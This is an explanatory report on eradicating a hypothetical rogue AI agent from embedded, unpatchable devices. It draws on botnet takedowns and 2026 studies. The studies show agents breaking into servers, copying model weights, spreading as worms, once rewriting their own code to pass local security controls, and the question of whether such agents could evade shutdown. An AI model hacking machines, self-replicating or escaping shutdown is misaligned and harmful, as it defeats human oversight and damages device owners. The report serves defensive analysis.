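# Eradicating a capable AI agent from embedded and unpatchable devices

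## Embedded devices, botnets and the meaning of eradication

An embedded device is a computer built into a product for a fixed job. Home routers, security cameras, television boxes and digital photo frames each contain one, and most owners never see the software it runs. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of connected devices of this broad kind at 21.1 billion in 2025, up from 18.8 billion at the end of 2024.

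Criminals have long broken into routers, cameras and other embedded devices and used them in bulk as botnets. Police forces, internet providers and security companies know a fair amount about disrupting botnets, but less about eradicating them. Removing a capable AI agent from these devices would be similar work, but harder. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act on computers over many steps. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Nobody has publicly reported a rogue agent running on routers and cameras, so the evidence on how to remove one comes from botnet clean-ups, malicious code that investigators have found in firmware, court-authorised takedowns, and laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves.

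### Where the software sits, and how an update reaches it

Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts it and runs its hardware. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, describes the simplest and most common design, in which a single chip has flash memory for code and fixed data and RAM for working storage. Flash keeps its contents without power, unlike RAM, so it also holds settings that must survive a power cut, such as the Wi-Fi password, usually in an area that a factory reset clears. Larger devices that run Linux, as many routers do, often have room for several copies of the firmware and can start from whichever is most suitable.

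This layout largely determines how hard an infection is to remove. Malicious code that exists only in RAM disappears when the device loses power, but code in flash may well run again after a restart. Persistence is the ability of malicious code to survive a restart, a factory reset or an update. A firmware implant, malicious code placed in firmware beneath the operating system, can be very persistent.

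An update normally arrives over the internet. The manufacturer builds a new firmware image and a manifest, a signed description of which devices the image fits and its place in the version sequence. The device checks a server at intervals or receives a notification. It verifies that the signer was authorized to issue the update, downloads the image, stores it and restarts. A small program called the bootloader then checks the new image and starts it. If the check fails, the bootloader must find or fetch another valid image. Designers generally leave the bootloader, or a minimal part of it, unchanged because a failed update there could make the device unreliable.

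Most of the code that fetches updates is in the ordinary firmware, not the bootloader, so an intruder who controls the firmware can stop the device from updating. According to the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026), criminals loaded some routers with a custom image that silently disabled the update function. The FBI describes those routers as "essentially permanently infected".

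### Why some devices cannot be repaired

An unpatchable device has a flaw that no update will repair. The term covers several situations, which differ considerably in who could still address them.

Sometimes a device's maker has gone out of business and can no longer fix its flaws. *Zavio IP Camera*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2023, lists eleven camera models from the Taiwanese firm Zavio with flaws that could let a remote attacker run code on them. Zavio was no longer in business, and CISA said that fixes "will not become available". No regulator can order a defunct company to write an update, so CISA could only advise owners to stop using the cameras.

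More often the maker still exists but support has ended. After a product's end-of-support date, its maker issues no more security updates and, under the joint British and American definition in CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), no longer looks for defects. Ending support is partly a business decision, and a maker can reverse it. After British, American and German agencies described how the Russian hacking group APT28 had exploited a flaw in older routers, TP-Link (2026) wrote updates for several models it had discontinued. But 28 of the 37 entries in its list of affected products remained unpatched, which TP-Link attributed to hardware limits, the age of the platforms and a lack of surviving units to test on.

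That pattern seems to be general. For *An Empirical Study on the Insecurity of End-of-Life (EoL) IoT Devices*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues tracked discontinued models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear for more than two years. They found over 3 million devices still running, more than 1 million of them at least five years after their end-of-life date. Researchers had discovered 182 of the 294 known vulnerabilities only after support ended. Makers sometimes issued late patches, but these were ad hoc and incomplete, and a late patch can give attackers useful information about the flaw.

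Governments have some influence here. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as Trovato (2026) summarises it, manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years or for the product's expected period of use, whichever is longer. The United States requires federal civilian agencies, but not households, to replace old equipment. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, the agencies have three months to list the unsupported devices at the boundary of their networks and one year to replace those already past their end-of-support date.

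Other products never had an update channel. In 2016 the security firm Cybereason examined a family of cheap cameras sold under many brands or unbranded. Nearly half a million of them were exposed to attack. Cybereason's chief executive told Krebs on Security (2016) that the cameras had no firmware update mechanism and that owners should throw them away. The cameras did keep a link to the manufacturer's cloud service for video, and the researchers found they could use it to reach devices behind a firewall. The manufacturer could add an update channel to its next model, but that would not fix the cameras already in use.

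A flaw can also lie in fixed hardware, or in code that the factory writes permanently into a chip. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Tegra X1 chip inside the Nintendo Switch games console, and no update can repair it on consoles already sold. In 2019 Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps because a stranger nearby could connect by radio and alter the dose. Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps* reported that the FDA, the US medical device regulator, believed the company could not adequately fix the pumps with software. This case is less clear-cut because the FDA recorded the cause as "device design", which is broader than a fault in a chip, though the difference hardly matters to the owner. A maker can replace such a product or warn people about it, and a government can press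 for a recall.

Finally, an update may exist that nobody installs. Sony quietly released one for more than 80 camera models in which an Austrian firm had found hidden accounts, but owners had to install it by hand with a separate program. These cameras can be patched, and their case is the easiest to change, since makers can automate installation and governments can require them to do so. Waiting for owners to act is less promising. Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27 Japanese internet providers and 328 device owners for *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* and concluded that security was a priority for neither group.

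### How a home router joins a botnet

A botnet is a group of infected devices that somebody uses together without their owners' consent. In March 2026, police in several countries took down SocksEscort, a service that ran on a botnet made up mostly of home and small-office routers.

AVrecon's operators searched the internet for routers with known flaws, broke in and installed the malware. Every 60 seconds, each infected router contacted a command server, the machine from which an operator sends instructions. The router and server exchanged "PING" and "PONG" messages until the operator sent a command. One command made the router connect to a relay machine, through which paying customers could send their own traffic. To a bank's website, for example, that traffic appeared to come from the router owner's home.

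Infected devices can make criminals a lot of money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* lists frauds committed through SocksEscort, including the theft of $1 million in cryptocurrency from one person in New York. The department's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* describes an earlier case, in which prosecutors alleged that four men infected older routers, rented them out for between $9.95 and $110 a month, and took in more than $46 million.

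Botnets differ in how they grow. With TheMoon, another family of router malware, the command server may instruct an infected router to look for more devices to infect, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers*. Some television boxes are infected before they are sold. Kaspersky's *Is your TV box renting out your network?* describes a backdoor that enters the firmware somewhere between factory and distributor, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Unofficial Android boxes make up a considerable part of the roughly two million systems that Krebs on Security (2026) attributed to the Kimwolf botnet.

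Botnets also differ in how infected devices receive instructions. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the devices pass instructions to one another without a central server, so defenders have no single machine to seize.

### Disruption, containment and eradication

The Justice Department's SocksEscort announcement uses "dismantle" in its headline and "disrupted" in its text. "Disrupted" is more accurate. American authorities seized a few dozen internet domains, and Austrian, French and Dutch authorities took down servers. They announced no cleaning of the routers themselves, and in its notice on AVrecon the FBI left owners to restart, update or replace their own equipment.

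Disruption means temporarily interrupting an operation while infected devices remain. Containment goes further by stopping spread and coordination, although copies survive. One standard tool for containment is a sinkhole, a server defenders control, to which they redirect infected devices from the operator's server. Another is a walled garden, a restricted connection on which an internet provider places a customer until somebody has dealt with the infection. Eradication means removing every working copy and every means by which one could return.

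Eradication in that sense breaks down into five tasks:

1. Find the infected devices.
2. Cut their communication with the operator and with each other.
3. Remove the malicious code.
4. Prevent its return.
5. Confirm that none is left.

Finding infected devices is difficult because routers and cameras seldom run antivirus software, and even a botnet operator's records give an uncertain count. SocksEscort had offered access to about 369,000 internet addresses since 2020, but its application listed only some 8,000 infected routers in February 2026. Addresses can move between devices, so the larger figure may not equal the number of machines.

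Removing malware from a device and preventing reinfection are separate tasks, as the AVrecon case shows. On some router models, a restart cleared the malware completely, but in at least one instance the command servers responded to the loss of a router by infecting it again through the same flaw. Conversely, a patch that closes the flaw may leave an existing infection in place. A device therefore needs both removal and prevention, and if it cannot be patched, the only way to prevent reinfection may be to shield it from the network or replace it.

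The last task, proving that nothing remains, gets the least attention. A model of the internet provider's role that Sombatruang and colleagues cite runs from prevention through detection, notification and remediation to recovery, with no separate stage for this proof. That is probably sensible for a provider dealing with ordinary crime, because a few leftover infections do limited harm. Proof is also hard to obtain, because an infected router that has stopped communicating looks much like a clean one from outside.

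### Why an AI agent changes the problem

Police can achieve a lot through disruption because most botnet malware depends on its operators to make decisions. An AVrecon router that loses its command server gets no further instructions. The re-infection that the FBI described also came from the servers, so seizing them prevents it, at least until the operators rebuild.

Some malware spreads without fresh orders. Mirai, the botnet malware behind several large attacks in 2016, constantly searched for devices that still had their factory passwords. But its programmers had fixed this method in advance, and it didn't work on a device whose password had been changed. An AI agent might choose its own next step. If defenders closed one route, it could look for another, and if they seized a server, it could try to set up a replacement. It could do this without a human operator who might be arrested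 or run out of money. A few surviving copies of the agent would then matter far more than a few surviving copies of AVrecon.

How far this applies to a router depends on where the model runs. An AI model cannot run without its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes it up. Storing the weights and running the model to produce outputs, which is called inference, both take memory and computing power, and cheap embedded devices have little of either. An agent might therefore keep only a small program on each router and do its inference on a larger machine elsewhere. That machine would in effect be a command server, and cutting the router off from it would leave the router as idle as any other bot without its server, unless the agent had a second machine ready. If a capable model could run on the devices themselves, defenders would have no such link to cut.

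## What AI agents have been shown to do on small devices

Three studies from 2026 help to show whether an agent could run on the infected devices themselves or would need larger machines elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often an AI agent could break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The study was done for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a team based mainly at the University of Toronto described a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used an AI model to choose its attacks. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported tests for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models,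 on television boxes and other small hardware.

None of these teams put a complete self-copying agent onto real household devices. Each tested some of the steps, in easier conditions than those on the open internet.

### What fits in a device's memory

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a machine needs to hold all of its parameters, the numbers in its weights, in memory. Developers can shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, at some cost in quality. At four bits per parameter, which is half a byte, a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 4.5 gigabytes:

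9,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 4,500,000,000 bytes ≈ 4.5 GB

That is a minimum, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the device's own software takes up room. Real files can also be larger than the formula gives. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a four-bit version of a 1-billion-parameter Google model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory. The file was 768 megabytes, compared with 500 by the formula.

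The table compares the 4.5 GB with rough memory sizes for common devices. Individual products vary a good deal.

| Device | Typical memory | Share of 4.5 GB | Likely role for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older home router | 64–128 MB | 1–3% | Relay only |
| Newer home router | 256 MB–1 GB | 6–22% | Relay, or at most a small part of a model |
| Security camera | 64–512 MB | 1–11% | Relay only |
| Television box | 2–4 GB | 44–89% | A smaller model, or part of a larger one |

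Most routers and cameras could do little more for a capable agent than relay messages between a larger machine and its targets, much as the AVrecon routers passed on traffic for paying customers. A television box with 4 GB, however, has room for a small model, though not the 9-billion-parameter one.

A model small enough to fit easily may not be very useful, though. Saxton gave the 1-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules and correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that a model of this size is far from able to plan a break-in.

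A larger model can also be split between devices. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the experiment, each box had 4 GB of memory and handled two of the model's layers. At half a byte per parameter, the whole model needs 13 GB, or a little under 0.9 GB per box, which is well within each box's memory. The researchers installed the model themselves, and no agent broke into any device. This part of the study tested whether the hardware could run the model.

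Together, the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. At that speed, setting up a model on one new machine would take 71 to 150 hours, according to Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026). The number of copies could therefore double about every three to six days at best, which fits Zhou and Freeman's own estimate of a doubling time of days.

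A group of boxes is also fragile. All 15 must work at the same time, because each holds layers that the others lack. If each box were online 95 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all 15 would be online together only 46 percent of the time. The test boxes shared one local network, whereas boxes in different homes would communicate over slower and less reliable links. An agent could keep spare copies of the layers, but that would take more boxes.

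Taking over more devices would not give the agent much computing power either. 量子位 reports an estimate for a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which has about two million devices. In groups of 15, these could run roughly 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips common in AI data centers. Multiplying 133,000 by the measured 0.39 tokens a second gives only about 52,000, so the higher figure must rest on some other assumption. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so an agent with money could rent 40 for $100 to $160 an hour. But two million television boxes would give it a place to run that no single company or government could switch off.

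### Copying a model onto an unfamiliar machine

An agent that spreads has to find a target, gain the ability to run code on it, get its model running there, and continue from the new copy. Ordinary worms have done the equivalent for decades, but they are small programs written in advance for particular systems. Getting an AI model to run on an unknown machine is fiddly even for an experienced programmer, because drivers conflict, memory runs out and software fails to install.

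Zhou and Freeman therefore tested that step separately. They had a 9-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, install another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on nine types of hardware. Qwen got Llama running on eight of them. According to 量子位, the hardware included a small Nvidia Jetson board, a Mac and a machine with a high-end gaming graphics card, so the result is better evidence that the model can handle varied hardware than that it can handle a cheap router. 量子位 also reports that the success rate for deploying models rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when later attempts could draw on notes from earlier ones. Fixed malware does not improve this way, and defenders facing such an agent could not assume that an attack that failed once would keep failing.

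Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to do the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the sequence in a simplified test on a network of eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

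The conditions in those trials favored the agent. The devices had a debugging port open with no password, and Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound for this reason. Huxiu adds that the first device already had the program on it. The agent spread an 8-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than GLM-5.2. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. That seems right as far as it goes. The agent in charge of the spread did not copy itself, and the trials did not show that the model it copied could take over the job. Zhou and Freeman similarly write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

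Models small enough to run on cheap devices are not capable enough to spread. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. According to Huxiu, they found that the scores of open models of up to 30 billion parameters rose about 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and extended that trend to GLM-5.2's score. But a small model could match that score and still be worse at breaking into devices or recovering from a failed installation, so the projection is a reason to retest small models but can't replace those tests.

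The projection counts models of up to 30 billion parameters as "small". At half a byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB, nearly four times the memory of one of the $55 boxes. Even if the projection is correct, the first capable replicator of this kind would probably have to run on a group of boxes, which would make it slow and fragile, or on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. An agent that fits inside a single television box would need to be several times smaller.

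### What Palisade's percentages count

Air and colleagues used servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), not embedded devices. Their study is still relevant because the agents had to break in as well as copy a model, and some copied themselves.

Most accounts of the study quote a success rate of 81 percent, which is the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when refusals are excluded. Claude refused the task in 4 of 40 runs, and 29 of the other 36 ended with a working copy on the target. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, or 33 percent. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates to about 73 percent for Claude and 15 percent for GPT-5.4. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, especially as some models accepted the same task when the researchers described it differently, but it is less reasonable for estimating how often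 a deployed model would do this.

The researchers had both models install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, instead of their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep on servers the agent cannot reach. A run counted as a success once the installed copy answered requests, whether or not it could attack anything further. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Claude could install another developer's model on a server it had broken into.

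The open models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs without a refusal (19 percent), and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 (33 percent). Air and colleagues then started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States, then to Finland, then to India, breaking in through a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

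That run shows that such a chain is possible, but it is little evidence of how reliable the chain would be. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent for the second copy and 6 percent for the third, again excluding refusals. With one attempt at each step, a chain of three would succeed about one time in a thousand, though a real agent could try again after a failure.

The servers were easy targets. Euronews (2026) describes their flaws as deliberately planted, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that each server had a single, simple flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally add. The servers also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers gave the agent its target's address. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which the researchers consider probably the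 main bottleneck. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B alone take up about 119 GB, so no television box or router could have been a target.

Still, progress has been fast. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills that replication requires. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating, although all were improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 percent of runs on Palisade's test. The newest model Palisade tested dates from March 2026, so the results probably underestimate what the best models can do now.

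### Borrowing a stronger machine

The Toronto worm got around the memory problem by installing an open-weight model only on machines with a suitable GPU. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent requests to a GPU machine and acted on the replies. If a GPU machine became overloaded or went offline, the requests went to another one.

Guan and colleagues released this worm 15 times on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and embedded devices, and let it run unattended for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

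It also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. When an advisory covers a supported product, owners can normally try to patch it before attackers exploit the flaw. If the maker has closed, as the camera maker Zavio has, an agent can still learn about the flaw from the advisory, but the owner has no patch to install. Wang and colleagues showed that many flaws in discontinued routers come to light only after support ends, so an agent that reads advisories could keep finding new ways into old equipment.

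The test conditions again favored the attacker. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none ran active defenses, whereas a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. The worm also began with access to GPU machines outside the test network, which stood in for machines it had already compromised, so the trials do not show that it could have started from a single camera.

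The more important limit for removal is that Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm or help it survive on a machine. That was responsible, but it means the spread figures are almost no help in estimating how hard such a worm would be to clean up. On a few occasions the agent rewrote its own code to get past local security controls, although nobody had told it to modify itself. The team had placed its containment outside the virtual machines because an agent in control of a machine can alter any safeguard on it. For the same reason, an infected router can't be trusted to report whether it is clean.

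### Where the off switch lies

An agent that calls a company's hosted model has the most obvious off switch, because the company can close the account and idle every infected device that relies on it. This is like seizing a command server, except that the server's owner is a known business that would presumably want to help. The company has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of ordinary customers, however, and the agent might hold several accounts, use stolen ones or move to another provider. Several companies could then have to act together to shut it down. The devices would still be infected afterwards, so closing the accounts would disrupt the agent without eradicating it.

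The Toronto worm depends on infected machines with GPUs, since by Guan and colleagues' own description the other machines cannot run its model. They write that disabling "any subset" of the infected machines would not neutralize the worm, because the survivors could share out the work and attack the cleaned machines again. That would not hold if defenders disabled every GPU machine the worm could reach, because the infected cameras and printers would then have no model to direct them. This is a much smaller job than cleaning every device, and GPU servers are more likely than cameras to have an administrator whom defenders can contact. But defenders would have to disable the GPU machines at about the same time, because a single survivor could serve the weak devices while the worm looks for replacements. Even an infected camera that has been idle for months could become active again as soon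 as a new GPU machine contacts it.

An agent that carries its own weights has no central off switch. Air and colleagues write that "every copy must be disabled." Nor could anyone withdraw the underlying model, because people around the world already have lawful copies of open weights. Some agents in Palisade's tests, without being prompted to, downloaded their weights from the public repository Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous victim. A repository could block such downloads, but an agent that already had a copy could still pass it on directly.

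Television boxes that share a model fall somewhere between these last two designs. Unplugging one box would stop its group from producing anything until the group found a replacement, although, as 量子位 says, it would make no difference to the network as a whole. Removing one box from each of the 133,000 groups in the Kimwolf example would stall all of them, at least briefly, but leave 14 in every 15 boxes infected. Zhou and Freeman ran only one group, so it is unclear whether an agent could repair thousands of them, or how quickly.

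### Could a rogue agent become impossible to shut down?

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade and co-author of its study, as saying that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could take its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

The concern predates these experiments. In *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude to test for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to deploy and spread itself without human control. Their group later became METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 METR published a "rogue replication" threat model, which, as Air and colleagues summarize it, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. Anthropic has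 since removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

METR's model predates any demonstration of an agent breaking into a machine and copying itself there. The 2026 studies provide some of the missing evidence on acquiring resources, since both the Palisade and the Toronto agents took over computers and ran models on them. They provide very little evidence on evading shutdown, because no defender in either study tried to stop the agent while it was spreading. Ladish's conclusion therefore goes well beyond what Palisade tested. It also depends on an AI taking its own weights, which the strongest models in that study had no way to do.

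Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert quoted by Futurism, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests. These are fair criticisms of all three studies as predictions about corporate networks, but they apply less to embedded devices. A discontinued home router has no security team and often no monitoring, and the open debugging port in Anthropic's test is more plausible on a cheap television box than on a company server.

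Watkins, a specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said modern models are so large that moving one would mean sending hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network, which would attract attention. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and unusual GPU activity are detectable in principle, but warn that both are routine in organizations that work with AI. Small devices involve much smaller transfers. A 4.5 GB model is about the size of one or two high-definition films, and a device used only as a relay doesn't need a model.

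Watkins also doubted that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could replicate itself at present, given the resources it would need. This is the most convincing of the objections for embedded devices, because a leading model would need too much memory to run at a useful speed on any plausible group of television boxes. But the necessary model size keeps falling. On Palisade's test, a model with 27 billion parameters did as well as GPT-5.4. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up 13.5 GB, about as much as the model that ran on the 15 boxes.

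Watkins regards human attackers who use AI as a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet by themselves. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, similarly called the threat "less novel than it seems". Air and colleagues also see fewer obstacles for a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent than for an AI acting on its own. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

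If a criminal released the agent, investigators could identify and arrest that person, who might have kept records of infected machines, as SocksEscort's operators did. But an agent that carries its own weights needs nothing further from the person who released it, so every copy would keep running after the arrest.

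## Finding and counting the infected devices

To remove an agent that carries its own weights, defenders would have to find every copy, but there is no register of the world's routers and television boxes. Researchers estimate a botnet's size by counting the traces that infected devices leave on the network, and their totals can differ a hundredfold depending on which traces they count.

### What each method records and misses

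| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhole log | Infected devices that look for a command server and reach the defenders' server instead | Devices that are off, silent or in contact with a different server |
| Internet-wide scan | Devices that answer a connection from outside, and sometimes their make | Devices behind a home router, and often the infection itself |
| Decoy device, or honeypot | Attacks on a machine that imitates a vulnerable one, often with a copy of the malware | Infected devices that do not attack, or never happen to attack a decoy |
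| Crawl of a peer-to-peer botnet | Devices that appear in other infected devices' contact lists | Devices that no list includes |
| Internet provider's traffic records | Customers' connections to addresses already known to be malicious | Other providers' customers, and malicious addresses nobody has identified |
| Maker's own data | Model and firmware version of devices that report to the maker | Unbranded devices, devices that have stopped reporting, and false reports from infected firmware |

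Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, combined scans, decoys and a provider's records with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that no computer uses. There is no ordinary reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic they receive comes from software searching for targets. Mirai's searches were recognizable because one number in each message, which other software normally picks at random, always matched the address Mirai was contacting. Only three addresses had sent such messages before Mirai appeared, but between July 2016 and February 2017 the telescope received 116.2 billion of them.

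The decoys imitated vulnerable devices and collected the malware that attackers tried to install. The researchers extracted the names of 67 command servers from these and other samples. They then checked how often customers of a large American internet provider had looked up those names. This gave only a rough idea of the relative sizes of the rival Mirai botnets, because it covered a single provider's customers.

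A lookup also doesn't always mean that a device is infected. According to Krebs on Security (2026), nearly 25 percent of the customers of Infoblox, a company that handles such lookups for businesses, had made one linked to the Kimwolf botnet. Those lookups showed that Kimwolf had probed the customers' networks, but the probes may have failed.

A manufacturer's data could be much more exact, if the manufacturer is honest. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes a large botnet of television boxes to Videostrong, a manufacturer that built and ran it for profit and so could not have been relied on to count the infections.

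### Why an address is not a device

Over seven months, Mirai's messages came from 55.4 million internet addresses, but the botnet had about 600,000 infections at its peak. Many providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so a single camera can appear under dozens of them.

Antonakakis and colleagues counted the addresses that were searching for new targets at the start of each hour and dropped any that had been silent for 20 minutes. By this measure, Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, peaked in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. An hourly count avoids most double counting, but it misses infected devices that are not searching at that moment. It also doesn't show how many devices Mirai infected over its lifetime.

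A count of addresses can also be too low, because some providers place many customers behind one public address. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, measured both errors using the random key that each infected device created to identify itself to the others. For four months in 2018, the researchers listed the botnet's members every 16 minutes, connected to as many as they could and recorded their keys. The table gives their results for ten days in March, when no software update was changing the keys.

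| Country | Keys | Addresses | Keys per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 765,729 | 1,024,643 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 26,142 | 25,937 | 1.01 |
| China | 55,845 | 15,166 | 3.68 |
| South Korea | 39,368 | 1,948 | 20.21 |

Counting IP addresses would overcount devices in Brazil, where providers seem to change addresses often, and undercount them in China, where customers share addresses. The Iranian figure looks accurate, possibly only because these two errors canceled out.

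Keys are an imperfect measure too, because a device that restarts and catches Hajime again creates a new key. Half the keys in that period lasted less than about 5.6 hours, so some of the 20 keys per South Korean address may belong to the same few devices.

Over the four months, Herwig and colleagues recorded 10.5 million keys and 5.4 million addresses, but never more than 95,746 active devices in any 20-minute window. That peak is the best guide to how many devices the botnet could use at once. The number of different devices that needed cleaning is between that peak and 10.5 million, and the data aren't enough to narrow that range much.

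Any such count also goes out of date quickly. On March 24, 2018, Hajime's operator added a new way of breaking into routers. The average number of active devices rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the next hour.

### Devices that a crawler cannot reach

A crawler starts with a few known members of a peer-to-peer botnet, requests each one's list of contacts, and then requests those contacts' lists. To run a sensor, defenders add their own machine to the botnet, wait until other members have its address, and log everything that contacts it.

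In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared crawlers with sensors over 24 hours in November 2012. They crawled eleven botnets and placed sensors in seven. In the larger of two Sality botnets, the crawler listed 22,351 addresses, of which 8,244 answered, while the sensor logged 912,090. The sensor therefore found 41 times as many addresses as the crawler listed, and 111 times as many as answered the crawler. In the smaller Sality botnet, the sensor found 113 times as many as answered.

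Most of the missing machines were behind home routers or firewalls, which let them make connections but not receive them. Sality left such machines out of its contact lists. ZeroAccess, another botnet in the study, included them, and its sensors found only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many addresses as its crawlers. The size of the undercount therefore depends on how a botnet manages its lists, so researchers can't correct for it with a standard multiplier. The sensors also missed between 1.5 and 13 percent of the addresses that had answered the crawlers.

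These botnets ran on personal computers, but a crawler would probably miss many television boxes too, because they also usually sit behind home routers.

Crawling can also produce false entries. Depending on the botnet, a crawler could not check 60 to 87 percent of the machines it listed. Rossow and colleagues found two other parties crawling the Zeus botnet under fake identities and had to remove those identities from their count.

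Decoys produce different results again. About half the Hajime infections that Herwig and colleagues found were in Brazil, compared with 10 percent in an earlier count by the security company Radware, which used decoys. Vietnam ranked in the top three in earlier studies and 24th in the count by Herwig and colleagues. Part of the difference may be real, because the earlier studies date from 2017, but the methods also differ, since decoys record only the attacks that reach them.

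### Recent counts of television boxes

The Chinese security laboratory XLab took over one of the command domains of Kimwolf, the botnet of about two million television boxes, and logged the addresses of the boxes that contacted it. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports 1.36 million addresses on December 3, 2025, 1.83 million the next day and 1.5 million the day after. Many addresses appeared on more than one day, so the three-day total was about 2.7 million distinct addresses.

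XLab concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. Its log was probably incomplete, because XLab had taken over only some of the command servers, different versions of the malware used different servers, and people in different time zones switch their boxes on at different hours. The true number could still be below 1.8 million, because a device whose address changes within a day can be counted more than once. In Rossow and colleagues' 24-hour count of Zeus, 193,495 addresses corresponded to roughly 140,000 machines. At the same rate, 1.83 million addresses would mean about 1.3 million boxes.

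A separate estimate supports XLab's figure. SecurityWeek reported that Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week and cautiously estimated that just over 2 million devices were infected.

Soon afterwards XLab's daily count dropped to around 200,000 because Kimwolf's operators had replaced their command servers, and most boxes no longer contacted the one that XLab controlled. The boxes missing from the count were still infected. A sinkhole count can therefore fall even when the botnet is as large as before.

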